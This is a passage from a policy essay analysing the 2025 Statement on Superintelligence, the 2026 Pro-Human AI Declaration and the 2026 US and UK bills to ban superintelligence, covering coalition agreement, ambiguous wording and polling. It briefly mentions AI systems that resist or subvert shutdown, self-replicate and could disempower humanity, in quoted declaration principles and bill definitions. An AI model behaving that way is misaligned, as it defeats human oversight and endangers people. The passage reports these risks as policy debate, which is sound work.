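But the 30% figure probably overstates how many people would refuse on any evidence. Respondents chose "never" for a technology that didn't exist, in a survey that described extreme risks. Some may have meant that they didn't believe anyone could make it safe, and a real scientific consensus might change their minds. When the same pollsters asked about AI at the level of human experts, only 17% said "never", which means many respondents object to a particular level of capability rather than to advanced AI as such. If the share who would always refuse is nearer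 20%, two-thirds support would require 83% of everyone else, which is difficult but conceivable.

Governments might also measure buy-in differently. An elected legislature could treat its own vote as evidence of public support, and a party can win a majority of seats with well under half of the votes. In that case a 30% minority would have no veto. "Never" advocates could reasonably object that this was not *strong* buy-in, but the statement sets no threshold they could cite.

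### Dean Ball's objection

Ball's argument against the conditional ban, put together from his posts and the debate, goes roughly like this:

1. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and any workable definition will also cover systems that people want.
2. Researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
3. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do this, and its monopoly would make tyranny more likely.
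4. Regulators can check specific facts about a product, but they can't verify that a completely general system will never do harm.
5. If the public has a say, people who stand to lose from AI will block it for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophe.
6. The catastrophe is too unlikely to justify these costs.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%".

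Ball's fear of a monopoly helps to explain why he would have stayed silent if the text had read "we shouldn't do this ever". A permanent ban has no safety condition to satisfy, so nobody has to build a test version, and governments have no reason to authorise a special group that would hold the monopoly he fears. But his other complaints apply to both kinds of ban. Legislators would still have to define superintelligence, and he doubts that governments could get the international cooperation they would need. So Mowshowitz had good reason to suspect that Ball would have spoken up anyway.

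Kokotajlo guesses that the drafters meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball. He may be right about their motives, but this doesn't answer Ball's argument that nobody could satisfy the condition without a dangerous monopoly. If Ball is right, he had no reason to want the concession.

#### Definitions and testing

Ball predicted that legislators who couldn't define superintelligence would draw a line between two products. They might, for example, allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

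Tegmark's safety standards would avoid the need for a definition, but it would be hard to show that a system meets them. A drug company tests its product on patients before asking permission to sell it. An AI company that did the same would already have developed its superintelligence, which the statement forbids. The builders of a nuclear reactor need permission before they start, and they can calculate the risk beforehand because they understand the physics and have a record of how the parts behave. An AI company that followed the reactor model would have no finished system to test and, at present, no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk.

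A "not yet" advocate can reply that the ban should therefore last until someone has such a theory. Researchers could study weaker systems in the meantime, much as engineers learn about large aircraft from small models. Whether that would be enough is an open scientific question. If Ball is right that it would not, the safety condition cannot be met without an exemption for testing, and someone would have to decide who gets it.

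#### Proof of safety

Ball pointed out that American aviation regulators check facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a chemical standard, rather than asking anyone to prove that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could draw up a list of such checks for a system that can do almost anything. Simeon, another participant in the online exchange, argued that people can prove a technology safe before building it, and that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power.

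Tegmark and thezvi gave a better answer to Ball's point about proving a negative. They ask for a risk low enough to accept, not for proof, and "scientific consensus" can mean agreement about a risk estimate. The practical difficulty is making that estimate. Estimates of flight safety improve as investigators study crashes, but nobody could study a superintelligence that had taken over the world.

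#### Public vetoes

Ball said he would not be very worried if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He expected a unanimous "no". He was worried about a body of union representatives and other interested parties deciding a broader question, such as whether the model would eliminate jobs. He thought they might block a GPT-7 that was harmless and very useful.

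Tegmark fully agreed that signatories had many different concerns, and he described some of them. Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Steve Bannon feared that American workers would live on handouts, and religious leaders thought that superintelligence would harm human dignity. Evidence of control might satisfy Mullen, but it would not restore lost jobs or resolve concerns about dignity. So Ball is probably right that many people would withhold their support even if the scientists were satisfied.

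Ball regards that as a defect, but the drafters could call it the purpose of the condition. If superintelligence would make most people's work worthless, those people have a serious interest in whether anyone builds it, and they may think they are entitled to refuse. Ball's objection is strongest against someone who signed only because of the risk of extinction and assumed the public would accept superintelligence once that risk had passed.

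#### Whether the ban would be worse than the risk

Scott Alexander challenged Ball's picture of how governments would carry out the ban, and asked why even that version would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends largely on how dangerous doing nothing is. In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control, a slightly different event, at over 90% if governments did nothing more to regulate AI. Even a modest risk of tyranny is a reason to reject the ban if Ball's figure is right, whereas almost any ban that worked would be justified if Tegmark's is.

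*What if superintelligence is just weak?*, a critique of one of Ball's essays, attributes Ball's lack of alarm to the belief that superintelligence would not be very powerful. The critic replies that it would only have to be more capable than people, not all-powerful, to kill everyone.

thezvi complained that Ball seemed to offer a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and handing it to an unchecked global organisation. In the later debate Ball did describe a third course. Companies would release AI systems, courts would make them pay for the harm they caused, and governments would gradually turn the lessons into safety standards over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether those standards might arrive only after superintelligence. "Maybe. Yes," Ball replied. A person who expects the first superintelligence to be harmless can accept that order of events, but nobody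 who shares Tegmark's estimate could.

In the debate, Tegmark again defended the statement's vagueness, which he called "not a bug, but a feature", this time comparing it to early calls for laws against child pornography. Ball had already answered his child labour example by saying that such laws are far easier to implement, and thezvi accepted this but doubted that it mattered. The difference matters for the exit conditions, because people can agree that they want a ban before anyone has written the definitions, but they can't tell whether a consensus is "broad" or buy-in is "strong" until somebody has defined those words.

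### Whether earlier technologies would have passed

One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, listing fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and mobile phones. The reader suspected the statement was an excuse to stop AI "more or less forever".

Probably none of these would have passed in advance. Tegmark more or less conceded this about fire and cars. People used them first, had accidents, and added fire codes and seatbelts later. He thinks this was sensible because people could survive those mistakes, but they might not survive even one with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence. If he is right about the danger, the conditions aren't unreasonable just because they are stricter than those for television.

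The two conditions are stricter than the rules for medicines, which weakens Tegmark's argument to Ball that the statement merely asks governments to treat superintelligence like medicines, cars and aircraft. Regulators approve medicines on the judgment of a limited number of experts, without waiting for the whole profession to agree. They don't require strong public buy-in either, and a company may sell an approved drug that most people dislike. The case for the two conditions therefore has to rest on superintelligence being unusually dangerous.

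The reader also lists moral panic as proof that the public had not accepted a technology. But plenty of people who complained about television bought one and came to accept it by using it. A ban on developing superintelligence would prevent people from coming to accept it that way. Using ordinary AI tools might partly substitute for that experience, but the evidence is mixed. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who used AI every day were among those most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Yet Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before, even as business use grew.

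Recombinant DNA may be the technology that has come closest to meeting both conditions. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine genes from different species asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed the following year on precautions under which most of the work could resume. Cambridge, Massachusetts, then paused some of the research at its universities while a panel of ordinary residents studied it, and allowed it in 1977 with extra safeguards. However, biologists could do these experiments on a small scale in sealed laboratories, and supporters of the research in Cambridge had to convince only one city.

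## Why groups agree on texts they read differently

Meeting the two conditions could take decades, and until then "never" and "not yet" advocates would have to defend the same ban while disagreeing about how it should end. Lawyers, philosophers and management scholars have studied similar agreements in courts, constitutions and company mergers. Their theories differ on why people accept a shared text and how long such agreements last.

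### Different reasons, vague words and silence

Suppose three flatmates agree, for different reasons, to keep no large dogs before they renew the lease in June. One is allergic, another thinks it cruel to keep a dog in a flat, and the third is worried about the deposit. They may still quarrel over a beagle because "large" is vague, and they haven't agreed on whether to allow large dogs after the renewal.

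People often confuse these three cases because in each one, people with different views accept the same words. But the cases cause trouble at different times. The flatmates' reasons don't matter until something changes, such as the allergic one finding a good medicine. The vague word matters when somebody brings home a beagle, and they can settle that by deciding what "large" means. They agreed nothing about July, so they will need to make a new decision rather than interpret the old one.

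The Statement on Superintelligence combines all three. Its signatories have different reasons for signing, words such as "broad" and "strong" are vague, and it leaves open whether the ban should end once both conditions are met. A precise definition of "strong public buy-in" would help both camps recognise when the conditions are met, but it wouldn't settle whether to lift the ban.

### Agreement without shared reasons

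The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement of the first kind "incompletely theorized". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges with different theories of free speech can still agree that the police should not have arrested a certain protester. Sunstein thinks such agreements make societies more stable and let people who disagree show each other respect.

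Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), adds agreement on abstract formulas. People can write "freedom of speech" into a constitution while disagreeing about what it protects. The 2025 statement's signatories agree both on a particular point, that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, and on an abstract formula, "strong public buy-in".

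The comparison with judges is limited because a verdict usually ends the dispute between the parties, while governments have to keep a ban in force year after year. People's reasons for supporting the ban affect when they will want to lift it. A reliable way to control a superintelligence might satisfy Yoshua Bengio, for instance, but not Johnnie Moore.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asks when an agreement among people with conflicting worldviews will last, and contrasts two kinds. A modus vivendi is like a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would harm its own interests, but is ready to pursue its aims if circumstances change, even if this harms the other. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious or philosophical doctrines support the same principles on moral grounds drawn from their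 own doctrines.

Rawls's test is whether a group would still support the agreement if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this test because both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Either side would have abandoned toleration once it had the power.

Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a democracy, but his test is also useful for a petition. If "never" advocates could write the law alone, they would keep the ban while the exit conditions were unmet, and most "not yet" advocates would do the same. Their agreement on this resembles an overlapping consensus, because each camp supports it on its merits. (Nate Soares, who thinks leaders may sometimes need to act without public support, is a partial exception.) But a dominant "never" camp would also delete the exit conditions, while a dominant "not yet" camp might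 add a duty to end the ban once they were met. The camps therefore have, at best, a modus vivendi on ending the ban.

This needn't be a serious criticism. Ferrara points out in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that Rawls meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal to strive for or a yardstick for judging societies. Few political coalitions would meet that standard.

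Rawls thought people also had to agree on how to assess evidence, since otherwise they could not tell whether anyone was following their principles. He called agreement on justice "worthless" without this. The statement's conditions for lifting the ban have the same defect, because the drafters did not set a threshold or say who would judge whether the conditions were met. This matters less for the demand for a ban now, since hardly anyone claims that the conditions already hold.

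### Ambiguity and deferral

Sunstein's judges avoid a quarrel by becoming more specific, whereas managers often do so by becoming less specific. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations need some "strategic ambiguity" because it promotes "unified diversity". Cappellaro and colleagues (2023), who review his work, explain that people with divergent views can speak with one voice by moving to a level of abstraction at which they agree.

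Eisenberg argued that ambiguity depends on the speaker and the audience as well as the words, and that a detailed message can be as ambiguous as a loose one. The literal meaning of "not lifted before," for example, is quite precise, but readers draw different conclusions from it.

He also saw that ambiguity can protect people in power. A manager who leaves the interpretation to her staff can later disown any reading that becomes inconvenient. Organisers of a petition could likewise disown their signatories' readings, even if they hadn't planned to.

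Constitution writers can avoid a decision more openly, by leaving a question for the legislature to settle "by law". In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) checked 120 issues in 981 national constitutions and found that 59% of the constitutions left at least one issue to ordinary law. Some clauses require legislators to decide, while others only allow them to.

Ginsburg and Dixon explain these clauses with two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rise when the parties distrust each other or face a deadline. Error costs arise when drafters settle something too early and get it wrong. Leaving the matter to later legislators can reduce both.

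Deferral, in Ginsburg and Dixon's sense, differs from silence because the drafters say who will decide. Complete silence could mean that they wanted legislators to decide, accepted existing practice, or never thought of the question. A clause letting a treaty conference end the ban would have been a deferral, but the statement has no such clause.

### The missing "the" in Resolution 242

Diplomats call a related technique constructive ambiguity. *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, from the Center for Israel Education (CIE), describes it as choosing an expression so ambiguous that both sides can accept it without giving up their contradictory positions. In a famous example, the ambiguity depends on the word "the".

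In the war of June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The UN General Assembly then voted on two draft resolutions demanding complete withdrawal. Both won a simple majority but fell short of the necessary two-thirds, according to Lynk's *Conceived in Law*. In November the Security Council unanimously adopted a British draft instead, as *Resolution 242* (1967), which affirms that a just peace should include "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict".

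Supporters of Israel have argued that "territories", without "the", does not mean all of them. Palquest, an online encyclopedia of the Palestine question, reports that Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the draft, and others described the omission as deliberate. On their account, Israel would have to leave some, but not necessarily all, of the land once negotiators had settled "secure and recognized boundaries". Advocates of full withdrawal cite the French text, which has "des territoires". Gulf News' *50 years later, Israel continues to ignore UN resolution 242* explains that "des" here means "of the". They can also point to the preamble, which declares the acquisition of territory by war inadmissible.

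The compromise gave later negotiators a common starting point. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979 and Israel left all of Sinai, so the missing "the" made little practical difference there. But the resolution did not settle who would keep the other territories, and lawyers and diplomats were still arguing about the article half a century later. It would be unfair to blame the wording for the conflict itself. The ambiguity made a resolution possible, since a text with "the" might have failed, as the General Assembly drafts did, and the Arab states would not have accepted one with "some".

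Both sides in the dispute over Resolution 242 claim that its words support them, whereas neither the "never" camp nor the "not yet" camp could find its answer in the statement's phrase "not lifted before". However, a "not yet" advocate could appeal to the "until" in the institute's own press release, much as Arab governments appeal to the resolution's French text.

### What openness gains and costs

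A text that people can read in different ways can attract more supporters. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a study by Giroux of "total quality management", a business method that spread around the world partly because the phrase had acquired so many meanings. Managers could also choose whichever parts of such methods they liked, so the number of adopters is little guide to what they did. Similarly, signature counts show how many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but not how many support a particular law. The count is still useful for Max Tegmark's aim of showing worried people that others share their worry.

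Open wording also lets people act together before they have settled everything. When Kenyans were writing a new constitution, both sides of the abortion debate wanted it to include rules on abortion, though they disagreed deeply about what those rules should be. Ginsburg and Dixon suggest that greater disagreement may even increase support for having some rule. But if both sides hope to win later, both have a reason to fight for control of the later decision. For a ban on superintelligence, that risk seems worth accepting if the alternative is to let companies keep building while the two camps argue about what should happen in 2040.

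The other main advantage is time to learn. South Africa's 1996 constitution left much of land reform to legislation, when people worried that redistribution might damage food supplies and exports. Officials later shifted grants from poor individuals towards larger groups and black farming entrepreneurs without amending the constitution. Many supporters of land reform criticised the change, since flexible wording can benefit people other than those who accepted it.

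Ginsburg and Dixon also find that constitutions with more "by law" clauses tend to last longer. In their model, each extra clause is associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement, after controlling for democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors. But trust among drafters may explain both the clauses and the longevity, by making it easier to postpone decisions and to keep a constitution going. Time helps most with questions that evidence can answer. Fifteen years of laboratory work might show whether people can control a superintelligence and still leave them just as divided over whether they should want one.

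Critics of open wording can reply that the camps will have to fight eventually. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) found that judges in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia had used delay successfully, but they recognise that delay sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict. The 2025 signatories may avoid that conflict, because the camps have to decide what follows only if someone meets the conditions.

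Mutual suspicion can start much sooner. A "never" advocate may suspect her partners of planning to build superintelligence once the public is calmer, while they may suspect her of planning to raise the standard of proof each time researchers come close to meeting it. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) note that unstated and differing aims make agreement difficult when a situation is already ambiguous. People can reduce this problem by stating their aims openly, as some signatories did in their comments, and the shared sentence can still allow both readings.

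It is harder to answer the complaint that an open text gives no mandate for any specific detail. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a merger whose planners deliberately removed details about the services at each site so that people would be comfortable signing. Nobody could cite those signatures as support for a particular arrangement. Likewise, a legislator can't tell from the 2025 signatures who the signers think should decide when to lift the ban. Organisers can ask people to sign a more detailed text later, but they will probably lose some signers.

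### When a shared text should split a coalition

These theories suggest four events that should split "never" and "not yet" advocates. They count as split only if organised groups publicly oppose each other over a text or how to apply it, not if a few signatories are unhappy.

1. **A text has to become law.** Legislators must define the vague words and say who can end the ban, so at least one camp may lose its preferred reading. The split should be milder if they leave the hardest question to a later body.
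2. **Someone claims that a condition is met.** The silence about what happens next then starts to matter. Without agreed rules for judging evidence, the camps will probably also argue about whether the claim is true.
3. **One camp gains a better partner.** AI companies might offer "not yet" advocates a strict licensing system, or a movement against all advanced AI might court the "never" camp. Partners in a modus vivendi have little reason to refuse such offers.
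4. **Opinion shifts.** A camp that can win alone no longer needs to compromise. It may also misjudge which way opinion will move. Some historians think that southern delegates in 1787 accepted a twenty-year limit on the protection of the slave trade because they expected population growth to strengthen them by then. The growth went mainly to the northwest instead.

The two camps should stay united while they face the same immediate opponent, because during that time they want the same thing from governments. It would count against the theory if a coalition split while that opponent was still strong and none of these four events was in sight, or if one stayed together through several of them.

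This is hard to test, partly because the events often coincide. A successful bill settles the details and defeats the common opponent on the same day, so either could have caused a later quarrel. Quarrels that begin during drafting, while the opponent can still win, are better evidence that the details caused the split.

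## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

The Future of Life Institute's next big coalition text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), kept the ban on superintelligence but reworded it. The declaration, released on 4 March, lists 33 principles, and the ban is the third. Many of the others address more familiar complaints, such as chatbots that manipulate children, so people could sign without having thought much about superintelligence.

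### The New Orleans meeting

Nguyen (2026) reports in a Verge article, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that about 90 political, religious, labour and community figures met in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the institute gives 26–28 January and is more likely to be right about its own conference.

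The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. At earlier conferences she had seen corporate interests take over the discussion because of the companies' size and money. In 2017 the institute had published a more optimistic set of 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar, California, whose supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis.

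According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting. Joe Allen of Humans First, who had also attended a trial meeting in Manhattan, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of attendees, so if everyone voted, about five people did not approve it. Nguyen doesn't name that principle, so we can't tell whether it was the superintelligence ban. The organisers had chosen the guests, which makes the near-unanimity less surprising.

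Javorsky kept hearing guests say they would "not have the luxury" of debating their other issues if they got AI wrong. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration but missed the meeting. She thought her union could push only so hard for child safety by itself, but that an alliance with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents would make lawmakers nervous. Both reasons fit the theory that a shared opponent keeps a coalition together.

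### Who endorsed it, and how much they endorsed

By November 2026 the declaration's website listed 908 people and 313 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed it. So did Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's AI division, although the institute that held the meeting had kept industry out.

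Several signatories of the 2025 statement also signed the declaration, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Johnnie Moore. Moore had called creating superintelligence immoral, but by signing he endorsed a principle that describes when people might be allowed to create it.

But his endorsement may not tell us much about that principle. In the Future of Life Institute's PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a line above the list reads "The signatories agree with the spirit of the following principles". A "never" advocate who dislikes the declaration's literal wording can therefore sign because she agrees with its spirit. Some signatories did the reverse in 2025. Tsvi, the researcher who disliked the 2025 statement's conditions, signed it because he agreed with its literal wording.

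The institute also wrote the preamble in its own name, so the endorsers didn't formally adopt its attack on the "race to replace" people.

Two organisations added comments, neither of which mentions superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles and added its own list of policies, including stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research.

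The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million signatures for the same declaration through its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*. Its signers agree to even less, endorsing only the five headings under which the principles appear, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". Someone who signs without opening the linked document won't see the ban on superintelligence.

### From "will be done" to "can be done"

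The superintelligence principle follows the 2025 statement closely, but the two differ in several places.

| | 2025 statement | 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | "Development of superintelligence should be prohibited" |
| Link to the conditions | "not lifted before" | "until" |
| Scientific condition | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" |
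| Public condition | "strong public buy-in" | "strong public buy-in" |

The first difference is only grammatical. The second matters more because "until" more strongly suggests that the ban will end once the conditions hold.

Replacing "will" with "can" makes the scientific condition easier to meet. If nearly all specialists trusted a control method, but the only companies ready to use it had a record of skipping safety tests, the method would satisfy the declaration but not the 2025 statement.

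The new wording favours the "not yet" reading because it makes the ban more likely to end, and perhaps to end earlier. A "never" advocate might have signed in 2025 expecting that companies would always be too reckless for scientists to trust. Under the new wording, their recklessness no longer counts against meeting the scientific condition, unless "can" means something like "can, given the companies we actually have". She still has some protection against the ban ending, because the public could refuse its support out of distrust for the companies.

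Some "not yet" advocates would not welcome the change, though. People who want superintelligence only if it turns out to be safe care about what its builders will do, so "will" is the better test for them. With the change, they would have to rely on other principles in the declaration, such as its demand for independent safety standards, to make sure that builders used the method.

Neither Hardin's press release nor Nguyen's article discusses the wording of the principle. The draft on the Future of Life Institute's conference website already has both "until" and "can", which suggests the changes came before the final editing. The drafters may have been paraphrasing, since the institute's press release for the 2025 statement also used "until". The new words are not evidence that "not yet" advocates had won an argument in New Orleans.

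The declaration also leaves out the 2025 statement's description of superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told the news agency AFP that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The 2025 description, outperforming people at nearly all cognitive tasks, sounds similar, but many jobs also involve manual work, so a machine could meet that description and still be unable to fix a roof.

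### Rules with no exit condition

The ban on superintelligence is the only one of the 33 principles with a condition for lifting it. Two others are especially relevant to "never" advocates. Under one, AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and shouldn't be designed so that they deserve it. The other forbids designs that let AI systems "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction".

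The rule on legal personhood is an unconditional "never" rule. It would forbid governments from making an AI system a legal person even if scientists discovered that the system was conscious and could suffer. Allen listed this among the points the guests agreed on quickly, so the coalition was evidently willing to adopt rules that would hold regardless of future evidence.

The design rules could restrict superintelligence even after governments lifted the ban. Developers would still need a way to shut their systems down, and could not let them improve themselves without human direction. Many researchers expect this kind of self-improvement to be the fastest route to superintelligence. Another principle is that "Humanity must remain in control". If the actor Stephen Fry is right that superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, that principle rules out superintelligence permanently,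 regardless of the superintelligence clause.

So the declaration offers much of what "never" advocates want if their main fear is loss of control. It offers less to someone who objects even to controllable superintelligence, as Moore may do. If scientists agreed that a system was controllable, and it obeyed every shutdown order, the rules on self-improvement and shutdown would give her no reason to keep it banned. She could appeal to the principles that protect families and require "democratic support" for AI's role in transforming society, but people would disagree about whether a particular superintelligence violated them.

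Putting these rules next to the superintelligence clause also has a disadvantage for her. If a notice at a swimming pool reads "No glass bottles. No diving until the lifeguard arrives," swimmers will assume that they may dive once the lifeguard is there, partly because the rule about bottles has no such condition. Lawyers often read statutes the same way. The 2025 statement had no flat rule for comparison, but the declaration does, so its readers can see that the drafters knew how to write one and chose not to for superintelligence.

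### What the poll asked

The polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online for the institute on 19 and 20 February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about three points, so the weighting probably explains the difference. The pollsters weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks, some of which asked about nonexistent politicians.

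Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, 80% preferred a future in which AI serves people, children are protected and companies answer for the harm they cause, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Majorities of both parties' voters chose the first statement, including 73% of Donald Trump's voters. That statement combined several appealing goals, so the answers don't show which of them people wanted.

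In the poll, 69% supported the superintelligence clause. The pollsters offered no opposing statement for it, and their sentence used "until" and "can", as the declaration does. Slightly more people, 76%, agreed with the unconditional rule against self-replicating and shutdown-resistant designs. That question also covered AI control of weapons of mass destruction, which few people would want to defend, so the higher figure may not mean that voters prefer rules without exit conditions.

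On its website, the institute summarizes the 69% result as a wish to prohibit superintelligence "until proven safe". This phrase omits the condition of public support and replaces scientific consensus with proof. Dean Ball's complaint about proof of safety is a fairer criticism of this summary than of either text.

### Arguments over party and China

Humans First, one of the endorsers, gave up on working across party lines within a few weeks of the launch. In March it had held a meeting in a New York church hall where Allen, once Bannon's colleague, appeared alongside organisers from the left. At a Manhattan town hall, apparently the same event, the organisers stressed that the group was nonpartisan, though Spitfire News found its social media full of Trump supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that a month after the church meeting, the group announced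 that it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, came from the Tea Party, an earlier conservative movement.

The rebranding doesn't seem to have been about when a ban on superintelligence should end. Humans First remained on the list of endorsers, so a group can apparently leave the cross-party organising and still support the shared text.

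The movement is also somewhat divided over how much AI it wants. Aguirre co-founded a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, in its comment on the declaration, warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. These positions are compatible as long as workers want the systems the coalition designs.

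On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for nearly 300 people. Axios had reported the day before that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would appear with Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, found that the two men were both angry at the industry but showed little sign of agreeing on how to regulate it.

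Their clearest difference was over China. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development. Bannon, who spoke directly after him, wanted to curb any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China, and wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. Pursuing both plans would be hard, since a treaty depends on the cooperation of the government that Bannon wants to cut off. Bannon said "We're not doomers", but that he would not give the companies "carte blanche". The remarks WKAR quotes from him don't show whether he thinks a ban on superintelligence should ever end.

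Sanders was much clearer on that point. He and Congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence, although the assembly's organiser had published a declaration that used the word "until". According to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the next day. The Future of Life Institute didn't treat these differences as an embarrassment. The October issue in its *Newsletter archive* is titled "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?" and describes the assembly as a "historic gathering".

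A "not yet" endorser of the declaration could reasonably support a permanent ban for now. But if the conditions were later met, she would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law, and the declaration she signed would be her best evidence that not all of the law's supporters had meant it to last forever.

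## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The same month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. The drafters had to decide questions the 2025 statement left open, including which systems to ban, what work counts as developing one, and who may end the ban. Neither Sanders and Casar's published summary nor the British draft makes the ban depend on scientific consensus or public buy-in. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

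### The American ban and pause

Sanders and Casar want to "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI" and "temporarily pause advanced AI development", according to their 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for safety and for reviewing models. Companies could then resume work on advanced AI under federal supervision, but superintelligence would remain banned.

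According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year. This is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that they had not yet released. They could apparently keep offering chatbots that were already on the market.

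In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the new department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

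The pause ends once the department has hired its staff and issued its rules, with advice from a board of experts. It doesn't require scientific agreement or public approval. This would give a lot of influence to whoever controls the appointments. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would write lenient rules. Senators who liked it could refuse to confirm a secretary, and the pause might then run for years. The temporary pause could outlast the permanent ban if a later Congress repealed the ban first, though that Congress would probably end the pause as well.

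### Whether the American definition covers current systems

The 2025 statement could describe superintelligence loosely because nobody could be prosecuted under it. Legislators need a more precise definition, but descriptions of the American bill differ.

| Text | Test of intelligence | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | None |
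| Announcement of 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | Can "overthrow human governments", or has "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" |
| Sponsors' summary | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity" |
| House bill, as The Standard describes it | Surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields | Can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

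In the three American descriptions, a system counts as superintelligence if it passes either test.

The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 statement. Under the summary, a system only has to match people on a "broad range" of tasks, while the statement requires it to significantly outperform them on "essentially all" tasks, which may be far more. The summary also doesn't make clear which people the system has to match. If it means most adults, a chatbot that translates, drafts contracts, writes software and explains tax law might already count as a superintelligence, because it probably does these things as well as they could. If it means the best specialist in each field, the case for counting the chatbot is weaker. Scher and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, and they expect AGI to arrive before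 superintelligence. The summary's definition would permanently ban some systems that are less capable than AGI.

Sanders's account of current AI makes the broad reading more plausible. According to *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian report by Інше ТВ on his essay for The Atlantic, Sanders wrote that for thousands of years only people had used language and solved complex mathematical problems, but that machines were now beginning to replace them.

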